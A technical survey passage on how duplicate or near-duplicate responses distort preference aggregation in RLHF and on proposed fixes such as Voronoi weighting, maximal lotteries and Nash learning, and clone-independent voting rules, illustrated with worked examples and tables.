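The left side is a weighted average win rate, and the fitted rewards again rank responses by it. The method is therefore still a Borda count, but it weights each opponent by its share of the space instead of its share of the samples. Procaccia and colleagues also describe the fit as an estimate of what training on data covering all of $\mathcal{S}$ would give, using the results of the nearest sampled neighbour for each missing response.

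### The theorem and its assumption

The main theorem is that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each annotator values similar responses similarly. Formally, this condition means that there is a constant $K$ such that no annotator's rewards for two responses differ by more than $K$ times the distance between the responses.

The proof moves from the old loss to the new one in three steps. First, it changes the weights to their new values while keeping the clone's weight pooled with the original's. It then splits the original into two identical copies, which changes no rewards. Finally, it lets the clone's win rates differ slightly from the original's. The changes in weights and win rates are both small when the clone is close to the original.

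The printed proof has a gap because it treats the smallest weight as fixed, but the corner of the square shows that a clone can take almost all of the original's weight. The theorem still holds because the equation above gives a more direct bound. When the weights change, the response whose reward rises most cannot have a lower predicted win rate against any other response than before, so $\lambda$ times the rise is at most the total change in the weights. The same reasoning covers falls in reward and changes in win rates. In the square, the pooled weights change by 0.09 in total. With $\lambda = 1$, no reward changes by more than 0.09, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is 0.9, which is a weak guarantee.

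How close a clone must be can also depend on the responses already in the set. Halpern and colleagues later restated the definition with a single $\varepsilon$ for all candidate sets, which is a stronger requirement than the 2025 proof covers.

The method relies heavily on the assumption about similar responses. Together with the Bradley-Terry formula, this assumption implies that annotators choose between two very close responses almost at random. The earlier case, in which $a$ beats $b$ by 62 to 38 but everyone prefers $b$ to its copy $b_2$, breaks the assumption if the copies are very close. Suppose that $a$ has half of the space and $b$ and $b_2$ have a quarter each. The weighted win rates are then 0.560 for $a$ and 0.565 for $b$, so $b$ still wins narrowly despite being less popular. Its margin grows if $b_2$ takes most of the region the copies share.

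One wrong digit can make a correct answer useless while barely changing its embedding. Annotators would then agree on which of the two responses is better, but the method would treat them as interchangeable, so the theorem would not apply.

Stable rewards may also be far from people's average rewards. The same paper proves that no method can reliably recover those averages from pairwise data, even with unlimited comparisons. In one population, everyone values $b$ above $a$ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In another, half of the people value $b$ above $a$ by 4.6 and the other half value $a$ above $b$ by 0.65, so $b$'s average advantage is about 2. In both populations, $a$ wins exactly a third of the comparisons, even though the average advantages differ.

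### Descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions focused on food, art or romance. The same model also played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
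| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The researchers built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew the topics of the two descriptions at random from the three in the table. For the second, they added "restaurants", a near-duplicate of food, as a fourth topic and left the annotators unchanged. The model wrote new text for every comparison, so each description appeared only once.

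The researchers trained a small neural network for 500 steps to learn the rewards from embeddings, each reduced to 1,500 numbers. They estimated the weights by scattering 100,000 random points through the reference space and counting how many fell nearest to each description. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted fit, romance had the highest in both, and each topic's average reward was roughly the same across the two datasets.

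The Borda count predicts the change under the standard fit. If annotators always pick the topic they like more and treat restaurants as food, the average win rates are:

| Topic | Three topics | With restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| Art | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Food | 0.467 | 0.475 |

Art does better than romance against food, so doubling the food descriptions helps art. The order changes once food and restaurants make up more than 40% of the descriptions, and here their share rose from a third to a half.

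These annotators' preferences, however, form a majority cycle, in which romance beats art by 70 to 30, art beats food by 70 to 30, and food beats romance by 60 to 40. Art was therefore not clearly the wrong answer. The experiment shows that an arbitrary choice of topics can decide the winner and that weighting can prevent this, but it doesn't show that people prefer the result. It also used one prompt, simulated annotators and topics that the researchers had imposed. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly, and they write in the published version that the methods need further study before anyone deploys them.

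The data also fell far short of what the theorem assumes, which is a known win rate for every pair of responses. The 2,000 descriptions make about two million pairs, and the network learned from 1,000 comparisons. It could do so only because it gives similar scores to similar embeddings, a property the theorem does not model.

### Outliers and the choice of space

Anyone who uses the method must choose an embedding, a distance and a reference space. Halpern and colleagues, who include the method's three inventors, say the guarantee holds only relative to those choices. Developers no longer need to detect duplicates, but they must specify when two responses count as close.

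One risk is that an unusual response gets a large weight because it has a large region to itself. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C head to head, but B overtakes A once C makes up more than about 43% of the samples. Under weighting, the same threshold applies to C's share of the space. If the responses lie on a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0.1, B at 0.2 and C at 0.8, C's region covers half of the line and B wins, even though there are no clones and A would have won with equal weights.

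C itself still comes last, because a large region gives more weight to comparisons with a response without making that response popular. Gibberish that loses equally often to every sensible answer would leave their order unchanged, but an outlier distorts the ranking when the leading answers beat it at different rates.

The weights also depend heavily on where the reference points lie. In the main Paris experiment, the reference space was a unit cube in 1,500 dimensions. If its coordinates run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's square, a random point is about 22 units from the origin. OpenAI's embeddings have length one, so after centring the descriptions typically lie within about one unit of the origin. Nearly all of the reference space is then far from every description. The description nearest to a distant point is roughly the one that extends furthest in that point's direction, so the weights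 partly measure which texts are at the edge of the collection.

The cube may contain many points that match no reasonable answer, so the researchers repeated the test with a space closer to the data, made up of all points whose coordinates are within a factor of two of those of some observed description. Romance again ranked first. But this space changes whenever someone adds a response, while the theorem assumes a fixed space. The boxes around the descriptions are also extremely uneven in volume. If one description's coordinates were all 1% larger than another's, its box would have about three million times the volume.

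Using real answers as reference points, by sampling more text from the same model, would undo the correction. If half of the model's answers are about food, about half of the reference points will be too, and most of those will be closest to food answers. The food answers then get about half of the total weight, as they would without weighting.

In *On the measure of Voronoi cells*, Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2015) measured the Voronoi cell around each random point by the probability that a new point from the same source falls in it. They proved that as the number of points grows, the variance of this probability, divided by its squared average, approaches a limit that depends only on the dimension $d$. The limit is 0.28 in two dimensions and 0.18 in three, and it never exceeds $6\,(3/4)^{d/2}$. In 100 dimensions that is less than four millionths, so nearly all responses would have almost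 the same weight, however unevenly the model's answers cluster. The result requires a very large number of points relative to the dimension, so it does not apply directly to 2,000 descriptions in 1,500 dimensions.

If the reference space is uniform, the method handles unclustered responses better in high dimensions. In two dimensions, responses scattered at random with uniform density get quite unequal weights by chance. *On the shape of the typical Poisson-Voronoi cell in high dimensions* (2025) describes how almost all the cells around such points come to have nearly the same volume as the dimension rises. A collection without clusters would then correctly get nearly equal weights.

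### Sharing weight between neighbours

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed a different weighting at about the same time, mainly for combining many similar tests into one benchmark score. They object that Voronoi weights can be very unequal for close neighbours and jump when two responses coincide. In the square example, if the near-copy is at $(1-t, 1)$, the original keeps a weight of only $t/4$, which shrinks to 0 as the copy approaches. When the two coincide, the tie rule gives them 0.1875 each.

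This is harmless with perfect data, because the two responses have the same win rates and only their total weight matters. But when each response has only one comparison, the fit nearly ignores one annotator's judgement in favour of another's. An attacker could also exploit this by adding a near-copy with a false label to take over the original's weight. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* names adversarial manipulation as one source of unbalanced data.

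Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a weighting that treats symmetric responses alike cannot both preserve each group's total weight and give all near-copies nearly equal weights. In their example, two distant responses weigh a half each. If every group keeps its total, replacing one response with a pair of near-copies gives each copy a quarter, by symmetry. Replacing one of that pair with two copies that are much closer still gives those two an eighth each, while the third near-copy keeps its quarter. All three are close together, but the third has twice the weight of either of the others.

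Voronoi weights preserve the totals, while the alternative favours equality between neighbours. It draws a ball of fixed radius around each response and splits the vote of each covered point equally among the responses whose balls contain it. An outlier can therefore receive no more than the votes within one ball. In the square, with a radius of 0.5 and balls that may extend past the edges, the three corners start with a third each. After the near-copy is added, it and the original get 0.18 each, and the other two get 0.32 each.

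However, adding a clone of one response can reduce the weight of a nearby response that is not a clone. On the line with A at 0.1, B at 0.2 and C at 0.8, a radius of 0.2 gives A a weight of 0.28. Adding a second copy of B reduces A's weight to 0.22, even if the copy is exact. Using these weights in the loss of Procaccia and colleagues would therefore not keep existing rewards stable in general. The choice of radius also affects the result. C's weight is 0.40 with a radius of 0.1 and 0.44 with a radius of 0.2, which is enough to change the winner from A to B.

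In the square, the balls around the original and the near-copy overlap by 87%, but in 1,500 dimensions, two balls with the same radius and the same distance between their centres overlap by about 0.01%, so the copy would get almost a full share of the weight. To avoid this, developers would have to use a much larger radius or far fewer dimensions. Berriaud and Wattenhofer give a sampling method for estimating the weights. The number of samples it needs does not grow with the dimension, but does grow roughly with the square of the number of responses. Estimating 2,000 typical weights to within 10% would take around $10^{16}$ random points per response under their guarantee, though this is a worst-case figure. They did not test the weights on preference training.

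### Clustering first

Procaccia and colleagues suggest addressing the shortage of comparisons by grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one option. In the Paris data with restaurants added, four topic clusters would make six pairs, with about 125 comparisons for each. They note that some clusters might still be near-copies of one another, so weighting could remain useful. They leave the effect of different clustering methods to future work.

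The choice of clusters can also decide the result. When each cluster has equal weight, romance wins if the algorithm groups food and restaurants together, and art wins if it separates them. Tideman called this kind of sudden switch a ragged edge when it occurred with ballots, and here it occurs with embeddings. Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest softening it with a hierarchy of clusters, in which food and restaurants would be separate at a fine scale and together at a coarser one. A developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each scale.

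## Replacing the reward score with a maximal lottery, from 2023

Weighting and clustering both keep a single reward score, but another proposal replaces it with the win rate for every pair of responses. The developer trains the language model towards a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Adding an exact copy of a response cannot change the total probability that such a mixture gives to the response and its copies, and the developer does not have to identify the copies.

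### A game between responses

The majority margin of response $y$ over response $z$ is

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y),$$

so a 60-40 win is a margin of 0.2. The margins for all pairs form a matrix in which $M(z,y) = -M(y,z)$. A lottery is a probability distribution over responses, and a lottery $p$ is maximal if

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } z.$$

A lottery that doesn't lose on average to any single response can't lose to a mixture of them either.

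Maximal lotteries are the equilibrium strategies of a two-player game. Each player secretly names a response, and the player whose response loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. The game is zero-sum and both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee an average gain. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that each can avoid an average loss by choosing responses at random with the right probabilities. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, Peter Fishburn in 1984, and notes that linear programming finds these lotteries efficiently.

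The lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% another, it always gives the first, so it does not represent people in proportion to their numbers. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses randomly among responses. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23 ballots from Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven, so the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

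### Why exact copies drop out

Suppose that a list contains a group of clones. Every outsider has the same margin against each member of the group. Take a maximal lottery for this list, and merge the clones into one response that has their total probability. The merged lottery is maximal for the shorter list, for two reasons:

- Against an outsider, only the group's total probability matters, so merging changes nothing.
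- The original lottery doesn't lose to any single clone, so it doesn't lose to an opponent who picks clones in the same proportions as the lottery does. In that contest the games between clones cancel out, because $M(z,y) = -M(y,z)$. What remains is the merged lottery's result against the merged response, which therefore can't be a loss.

If the shorter list has only one maximal lottery, the group's total probability must equal the single response's probability before it was copied. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that the maximal lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between options.

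In the 23 ballots, a copy of C shares C's 1/11 and leaves A and B alone, whereas under the Copeland rule it made B the winner. The argument also allows any preferences within the group. In the case where $a$ beats $b$ by 62 to 38 and everyone ranks $b_2$ just below $b$, the lottery gives $a$ with or without $b_2$. (Maximal lotteries also have a probabilistic form of composition consistency, so they divide a group's probability by a maximal lottery among its members.)

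A copy that does no better than the original against any response is harmless, even if its margins differ from the original's, because moving its probability to the original can't make the lottery worse. Clumsy copies, which were the most effective way to raise an answer's Borda count, therefore have no effect here. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to prove this protection for a more cautious kind of lottery.

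### Training towards the equilibrium

A language model can write far too many responses for anyone to list their margins and solve the game directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a way to approach the equilibrium by training. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. The language model then trains towards the policy $\pi$ that solves

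$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$.

Even before this training starts, a preference model has an advantage over a reward model. A response's reward depends on which other responses it was compared with, so the sampling distribution implicitly weights the Borda count. A preference model instead predicts the win rate for each pair, and with enough data and a flexible enough network, that prediction doesn't depend on how often the pair appeared. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that when data is limited, predictions are still better for the kinds of response that appear more often.

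The simplest training method is self-play, in which each response earns a reward equal to its win rate against the model's own current output. This is still an average win rate, as in the Borda count, but the opponents change as the model changes. At the equilibrium, every response the model gives wins exactly half the time against the model's output. However, the model may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Standard algorithms deal with this by averaging the models from all rounds, but keeping many large language models takes a lot of storage.

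Munos and colleagues avoid the averaging with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Its opponent is a blend of the current model and the base model. With step size $\alpha$ and penalty weight $\beta$, each round computes

$$\tilde{\pi}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\beta}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde{\pi}_t(y)\,e^{\alpha P(y \succ \tilde{\pi}_t)}.$$

With suitable step sizes, the model after $T$ rounds is provably within KL divergence $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ of the equilibrium of a game that penalizes leaving the base model, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, so it doesn't guarantee reaching the exact maximal lottery. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately, which a neural network can't do.

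In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge, the best version of Nash-MD beat a standard RLHF model about 60% of the time, while plain self-play did so 49% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison because the methods relied on different learned models of preference. The experiment didn't test how the methods handle duplicate responses.

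*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) connected this method to voting theory. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate of $y$ over $z$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 M(y,z)$. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the best strategies. The exact solution of the Nash learning objective is therefore a maximal lottery, and algorithms that approximate the solution approximate the lottery. The result still holds if indifferent annotators must choose and do so at random, since each response then gets half a win on average.

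### Red, green and blue

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with five people's favourite colours:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Without green, both rules pick blue, which beats red by three votes to two. Adding green gives red seven Borda points, blue six and green two, so the Borda count picks red. The maximal lottery still picks blue, because blue beats each of the others by three votes to two.

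This example tests independence of clones, although they present it as a test of Arrow's IIA. It adds an option while opinions stay fixed. Everyone ranks green immediately below red, so the two are clones, and the Borda count fails for the same reason as in the earlier cases.

The researchers then trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name a favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from a simulated population. One copy learned by standard RLHF, using a second copy as its reward model. Another learned by a self-play method that Swamy and colleagues had introduced in 2024, which samples several responses at once and rewards each by its average win rate against the others. The paper describes the resulting probabilities only approximately:

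| Simulated preferences | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only | Blue, close to 1 | Blue, close to 1 |
| Red, green and blue, as above | Red, close to 1 | Blue, close to 1 |
| Three colours in a majority cycle | One arbitrary colour (green in this run), 1 | Each colour, about 1/3 |

Both methods did what the theory predicts. However, the self-play method used the vote share for each pair of colours in the dataset instead of a learned preference model, and any colour in the dataset automatically beat any word outside it. Training had no penalty for moving away from the base model, and a tenth of every batch was drawn evenly from the three colour words. The experiment shows that self-play can find the lottery when there are three possible answers and the win rates are known, but it didn't test self-play on long texts with win rates estimated by a network.

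### What remains of independence of irrelevant alternatives

Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of Arrow's IIA that applies to comparisons between lotteries. Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarise a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, in which people rank lotteries over options as well as the options themselves. This version of IIA requires that if everyone's preferences among lotteries over red and blue stay the same, the collective preference among those lotteries also stays the same, whatever people think of green. Under certain assumptions about individual preferences, only one rule satisfies this condition, respects unanimity and treats all voters alike, and the lottery it ranks first is the maximal lottery. Arrow's impossibility result does not apply because the theorem restricts preferences over lotteries and allows cycles among single options.

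Under a maximal lottery, adding an option can still change the probability of an existing one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives an example in which a third option raises an existing option's probability from 0 to 1/3. With only A and B, B has probability 0 because A beats it. Then C is added, which beats A but loses to B. If all three margins are equal, each option now has probability 1/3.

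A more limited guarantee is that removing an option the lottery never picks leaves the lottery maximal, because it still doesn't lose to any remaining option. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists a property of this kind, agenda consistency, among the advantages of maximal lotteries. So when the lottery is unique, a new response can change the existing probabilities only if it gets some probability itself. In the colour example, green gets none, so adding it leaves the other probabilities the same.

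### Near-copies and near-ties

The protection against exact clones doesn't fully extend to approximate ones. Halpern and colleagues state that approximate clones can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original. They don't give an example, but near-tied majorities are enough to produce one.

Suppose that 1,001 annotators compare A and B, and A wins by 501 to 500. The lottery always gives A. Now add B′, which differs from B by one adjective. One annotator, who values all three almost equally, ranks B′ above A and A above B. Everyone else ranks B and B′ together. B′ therefore beats A by 501 to 500, and the lottery depends on how B does against B′:

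| B against B′ | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B′ wins | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B wins 501 to 500 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| B wins 505 to 496 | 82% | 9% | 9% |

One person's view of an adjective can thus reduce A's probability to zero. The lottery is this sensitive because it depends on the directions and relative sizes of the margins, however small they all are. Dividing every margin by a thousand would leave the equilibrium unchanged.

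The problem arises only with narrow majorities. If A beat B by 60 to 40, B′ could overtake A only if more than a tenth of all annotators preferred A to B but B′ to A, and a close copy wouldn't change that many preferences. More generally, if a list has a unique lottery, adding a close enough copy barely changes each group's total probability. But how close the copy must be depends on the margins, so no single distance works for every list, and the definition in Halpern and colleagues' survey requires one that does.

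Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves that any voting rule that follows the majority when there are two options can fail in the same way, however close the clones are. Such a rule has to switch winners somewhere near a tie, and two near-copies can fall on opposite sides of that point.

Small changes in who is voting can have a similar effect. In an example from Munos and colleagues with three types of people, the lottery shifts smoothly as the mix of types changes, while a reward model jumps from one response to another. The lottery's shift stays smooth as long as no majority reverses. Khalaf and colleagues describe an English-speaking group in which model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and a Spanish-speaking group in which the three form a cycle, with every margin equal to 0.6. If 49% of voters are English speakers, the lottery chooses models 1 and 3 with a probability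 of about 49.5% each. At 51%, it always chooses model 1.

The proposed remedy is a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of plausible populations. It was tested on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, with the votes grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which served some language groups poorly. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models and had a better worst-case win rate.

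### Prediction errors and the base model

In practice, the game uses win rates predicted by a network, which may score two paraphrases slightly differently even if no person does. Exact clones then become approximate ones. Narrow majorities are also hard to measure. Detecting a split of 501 to 500 would take millions of comparisons of that one pair, because after one million the standard error is still as large as the lead. A more serious risk is that the preference model wrongly predicts that some unusual response beats every other, in which case the exact equilibrium gives that response all the probability.

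Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty partly for this reason, since the preference model is likely to be more accurate on text resembling its training data. The penalty changes the target. The new game has a single equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\; e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}.$$

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best.

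This target is much less sensitive to near-ties. In the example with 1,001 annotators and one-vote margins, win rates differ by at most 0.001, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalised equilibrium stays within about 1% of the base model's proportions.

The penalty makes duplicates in the base model matter again. In the two-colour case, blue's win rate against any mixture is 0.1 higher than red's. If the base model produces the two equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model outputs blue 73% of the time. If the base model instead divides its output equally between blue, red and an exact copy of red, blue falls to 58%, and it would fall below half if $\beta$ were above about 0.14. The exact lottery's protection against clones therefore doesn't fully carry over to the penalised version, which depends on the base model's totals just as standard training does.

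### Strong minorities and the welfare guarantee

Majority margins can favor an answer that most people slightly prefer over one that a minority strongly prefers. Suppose that 19% of people value the first of two answers at 1 and the second at 0, while the other 81% value the first at 0 and the second at 0.1. Suppose also that each person picks $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$, the Bradley-Terry formula, where $u$ gives that person's values and a larger $\eta$ makes choices less random. The minority then choose more consistently than the majority, but this may not be enough for their answer to win. With $\eta = 5$, the first answer wins 49.5% of comparisons, so the lottery always gives the second. The second answer has an average value of 0.081, compared with 0.19 for the first.

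Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a limit on how bad this can get. They assume that every value is between 0 and 1, that people choose by the formula above and that the win rates are known. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. For maximal lotteries it is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

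The proof is short. The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ lies between straight lines over the relevant range, so win rates put limits on average values. Writing $U$ for average value, Gölz and colleagues show that

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(y) - \left(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\right)U(z).$$

The same inequality holds for mixtures. If $y$ is a maximal lottery and $z$ is the best possible policy, $y$ wins against $z$ at least half the time, so the left side isn't negative. Rearranging gives the formula.

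The table turns the formula into a guaranteed share of the best average value, alongside the share that they prove for the Borda count:

| $\eta$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

The Borda count may do better than the figures in its column, because the proof gives only a lower limit, but its worst case is still strictly worse than the lottery's. When there are many responses and each person makes only one comparison, no rule can improve on the lottery's guarantee. The 39% guarantee is weak in absolute terms because the comparisons provide so little information. Majority rule can miss a minority with strong preferences, but other rules can't reliably detect one from the same data either.

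With the KL penalty, Nash learning still achieves at least the same share of the best value, but the comparison now covers only policies that stay as close to the base model. If the base model rarely writes good answers, that best value may be low.

RLHF has no comparable protection, and duplicates are one way to produce its worst case. Suppose that 97% of people value responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0, with $\eta = 5$ again. The base model almost never writes $c$, so under a strict limit on divergence from it, training can only choose between $a$ and $b$. Response $a$ is worth 0.194 on average and $b$ only 0.03, and $a$ beats $b$ 71% of the time. But $b$ does slightly better against $c$, winning 3.6% of comparisons to $a$'s 3.2%. If the candidate set contains 109 versions of $c$, the comparisons with $c$ outweigh the one between $a$ and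 $b$, and the Borda count puts $b$ above $a$.

RLHF then moves towards $b$ because of copies of $c$, a response that the model hardly ever gives. In Nash learning, the opponent is under the same limit and can hardly ever give $c$ either, so the direct comparison between $a$ and $b$ determines the result, and the model moves towards $a$. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with $\eta$, while Nash learning's loss stays within the bound given by the formula above.

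## Voting rules that ignore clones, 2024 to 2025

Nash learning drops the single reward score. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues proposed a smaller change, which keeps most of the usual training but adds an explicit vote under a rule the developer chooses. A developer worried about duplicates could choose a rule with independence of clones (IoC). How much this would help depends on where the vote takes place and how training uses the result.

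### Where to hold the vote

One option is to vote before training the reward model. In ordinary RLHF with rankings, a single annotator ranks the responses to each prompt. Conitzer and colleagues would instead have a jury rank them and use a voting rule to merge the jury's rankings into one. The reward model would learn from this merged ranking. They call this reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF). An independence-of-clones (IoC) rule works here if it produces a full ranking, not just a winner.

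Another form of RLCHF merges ratings. The developer trains a model $\psi$ that predicts how a person with characteristics $f_i$ would rate a response, then applies it to a representative sample of $N$ people. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\,\dots,\,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big),$$

where $W$ combines the ratings, for example by averaging them. An IoC voting rule has no place here, because $W$ handles one response at a time and there is no list to rank. It is also less necessary. If people's ratings don't depend on what else is on offer, a copy of one response can't change the score of another. In a more general version of the proposal, however, $\psi$ also takes the candidate set as an input, which would let duplicates matter again.

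Raters can also gain by exaggerating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6. The first person can report 0 instead, which lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. The median would stay at 6.

The third possibility is a simulated collective decision. The developer predicts everyone's ratings of a list of responses and uses a voting rule to pick a winner. The language model can be trained to imitate the winners, or the developer can instead hold a simulated vote whenever a user asks a question. An IoC rule fits well here because the list is fixed and every simulated voter rates every response. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest electing several responses and presenting them as bullet points, but IoC for single winners doesn't prevent repeated answers in such a list.

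Both forms of RLCHF end with ordinary reinforcement learning, so duplicates in the base model's output can still matter, whatever voting rule produced the rewards.

### Two rules on twelve ballots

Berker and colleagues give a set of 12 ballots that shows what IoC guarantees and what it leaves open:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a1 | a2 | b | c |
| 2 | a2 | a1 | b | c |
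| 4 | b | c | a2 | a1 |
| 3 | c | a2 | a1 | b |

No voter ranks b or c between a1 and a2, so a1 and a2 are clones. Plurality elects b with four first-place votes, but without a2, a1 would win with five.

Single transferable vote (STV), which is the alternative vote when there is one winner, gives these first-place totals in each round:

| Round | a1 | a2 | b | c | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
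| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | a2 |
| 2 | 5 | – | 4 | 3 | c |
| 3 | 8 | – | 4 | – | b |

The winner is a1. If a2 had never been on the ballot, the count would have started at round 2 and ended the same way.

Ranked pairs works through the head-to-head majorities as follows:

| Majority | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a2 over a1 | 9 to 3 | Keep |
| b over c | 9 to 3 | Keep |
| a1 over b, and a2 over b | 8 to 4 | Keep both |
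| c over a1, and c over a2 | 7 to 5 | Skip both |

The rule skips the last two majorities because they would complete cycles, since a1 already beats b and b beats c. The remaining majorities give the ranking a2, a1, b, c. If either clone is removed, the other wins.

Both rules elect one of the clones, as IoC requires, but STV elects the one that 9 of the 12 voters like less. It eliminates a2 in the first round because a2 has the fewest first-place votes. The seven voters who put b or c first all prefer a2 to a1, but STV has not yet counted that part of their ballots.

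The consequences are worse if the reward model learns from the full ranking. STV ranks options in reverse order of elimination, which gives a1, b, c, a2, with the clones first and last. This is compatible with IoC, because the ranking version of the property depends only on the position of a group's highest member.

Suppose the reward model treats a1 and a2 as the same answer and gives them one score. If the developer splits the ranking into pairs, this shared answer wins once and loses once against each of b and c, while b beats c. A Bradley-Terry fit to these pairs scores b highest, about 0.53 above the shared answer. Without a2, the ranking would have been a1, b, c, and the shared answer would have come first. Adding a2 therefore changes which answer the reward model scores highest, even though the voting rule is independent of clones.

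Ranked pairs avoids this because its ranking keeps the clones together. Training on a single consistent ranking also avoids the Borda count's problem with duplicates, since a higher-ranked response does at least as well against every opponent as a lower-ranked one.

### Choosing the best clone

Composition consistency closes the gap that STV exposes. It requires a rule to give the same result whether it counts all the options at once or works in two stages, first choosing among groups of clones and then among the members of the winning group. In symbols, for every way $\mathcal{K}$ of dividing the options into clone groups,

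$$f(\sigma) = \bigcup_{K \in f(\sigma^{\mathcal{K}})} f(\sigma|_K),$$

where $f(\sigma)$ is the set of winners on the ballots $\sigma$, $\sigma^{\mathcal{K}}$ is the same ballots with each group merged into one option, and $\sigma|_K$ is the ballots with only the members of $K$ on them.

STV fails this test on the 12 ballots because the two-stage count elects a2, while the direct count elects a1. The two-stage count first merges a1 and a2 into a group with five first places, while b has four and c has three. STV eliminates c, and the group beats b by 8 to 4. Within the group, a2 beats a1 by 9 to 3.

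Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier defined the property in 1996, apparently without knowing of Tideman's work. Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones, and they check which of the known IoC rules meet the stronger standard. Most do not:

| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition consistent |
|---|---|---|
| STV | Yes | No |
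| Schulze | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs, listing the winners under every possible tie-break | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, with one fixed voter's ballot breaking ties | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, listing the winners with each voter as tie-breaker | Yes | No |
| Uncovered set (one version) | Yes | Yes |

The uncovered set excludes option A if some option B beats A and every option that beats B also beats A. It has limited use for choosing a response because it contains a single option only when there is a Condorcet winner.

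The Schulze rule fails in a different way from STV. It compares chains of majority wins, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. An option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Berker and colleagues give 15 ballots in which b and c are clones and 8 voters prefer b to c. But c beats a by 7 votes, a beats d by 5, and d beats b by 3, so c has a chain of strength 3 to b. The strongest chain from b to c also has strength 3, so b and c tie. In a two-stage count, a and d would not affect the choice between the clones, and b would win.

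Composition consistency could also save annotators' time. A developer could ask people to rank a few distinct answers, hold a second vote on the wording of the winner, and get the same result as if everyone had ranked every version. Under STV, the two procedures can give different results.

### Adding the property to any rule

Berker and colleagues also show how to make any neutral rule (one that treats all options alike) composition consistent. Their method finds every group of clones on the ballots and arranges the groups in a PQ-tree, with the full set of options at the top and single options at the bottom. It then applies the original rule to choose a branch at the top, then a branch within that one, and so on until it reaches a single option.

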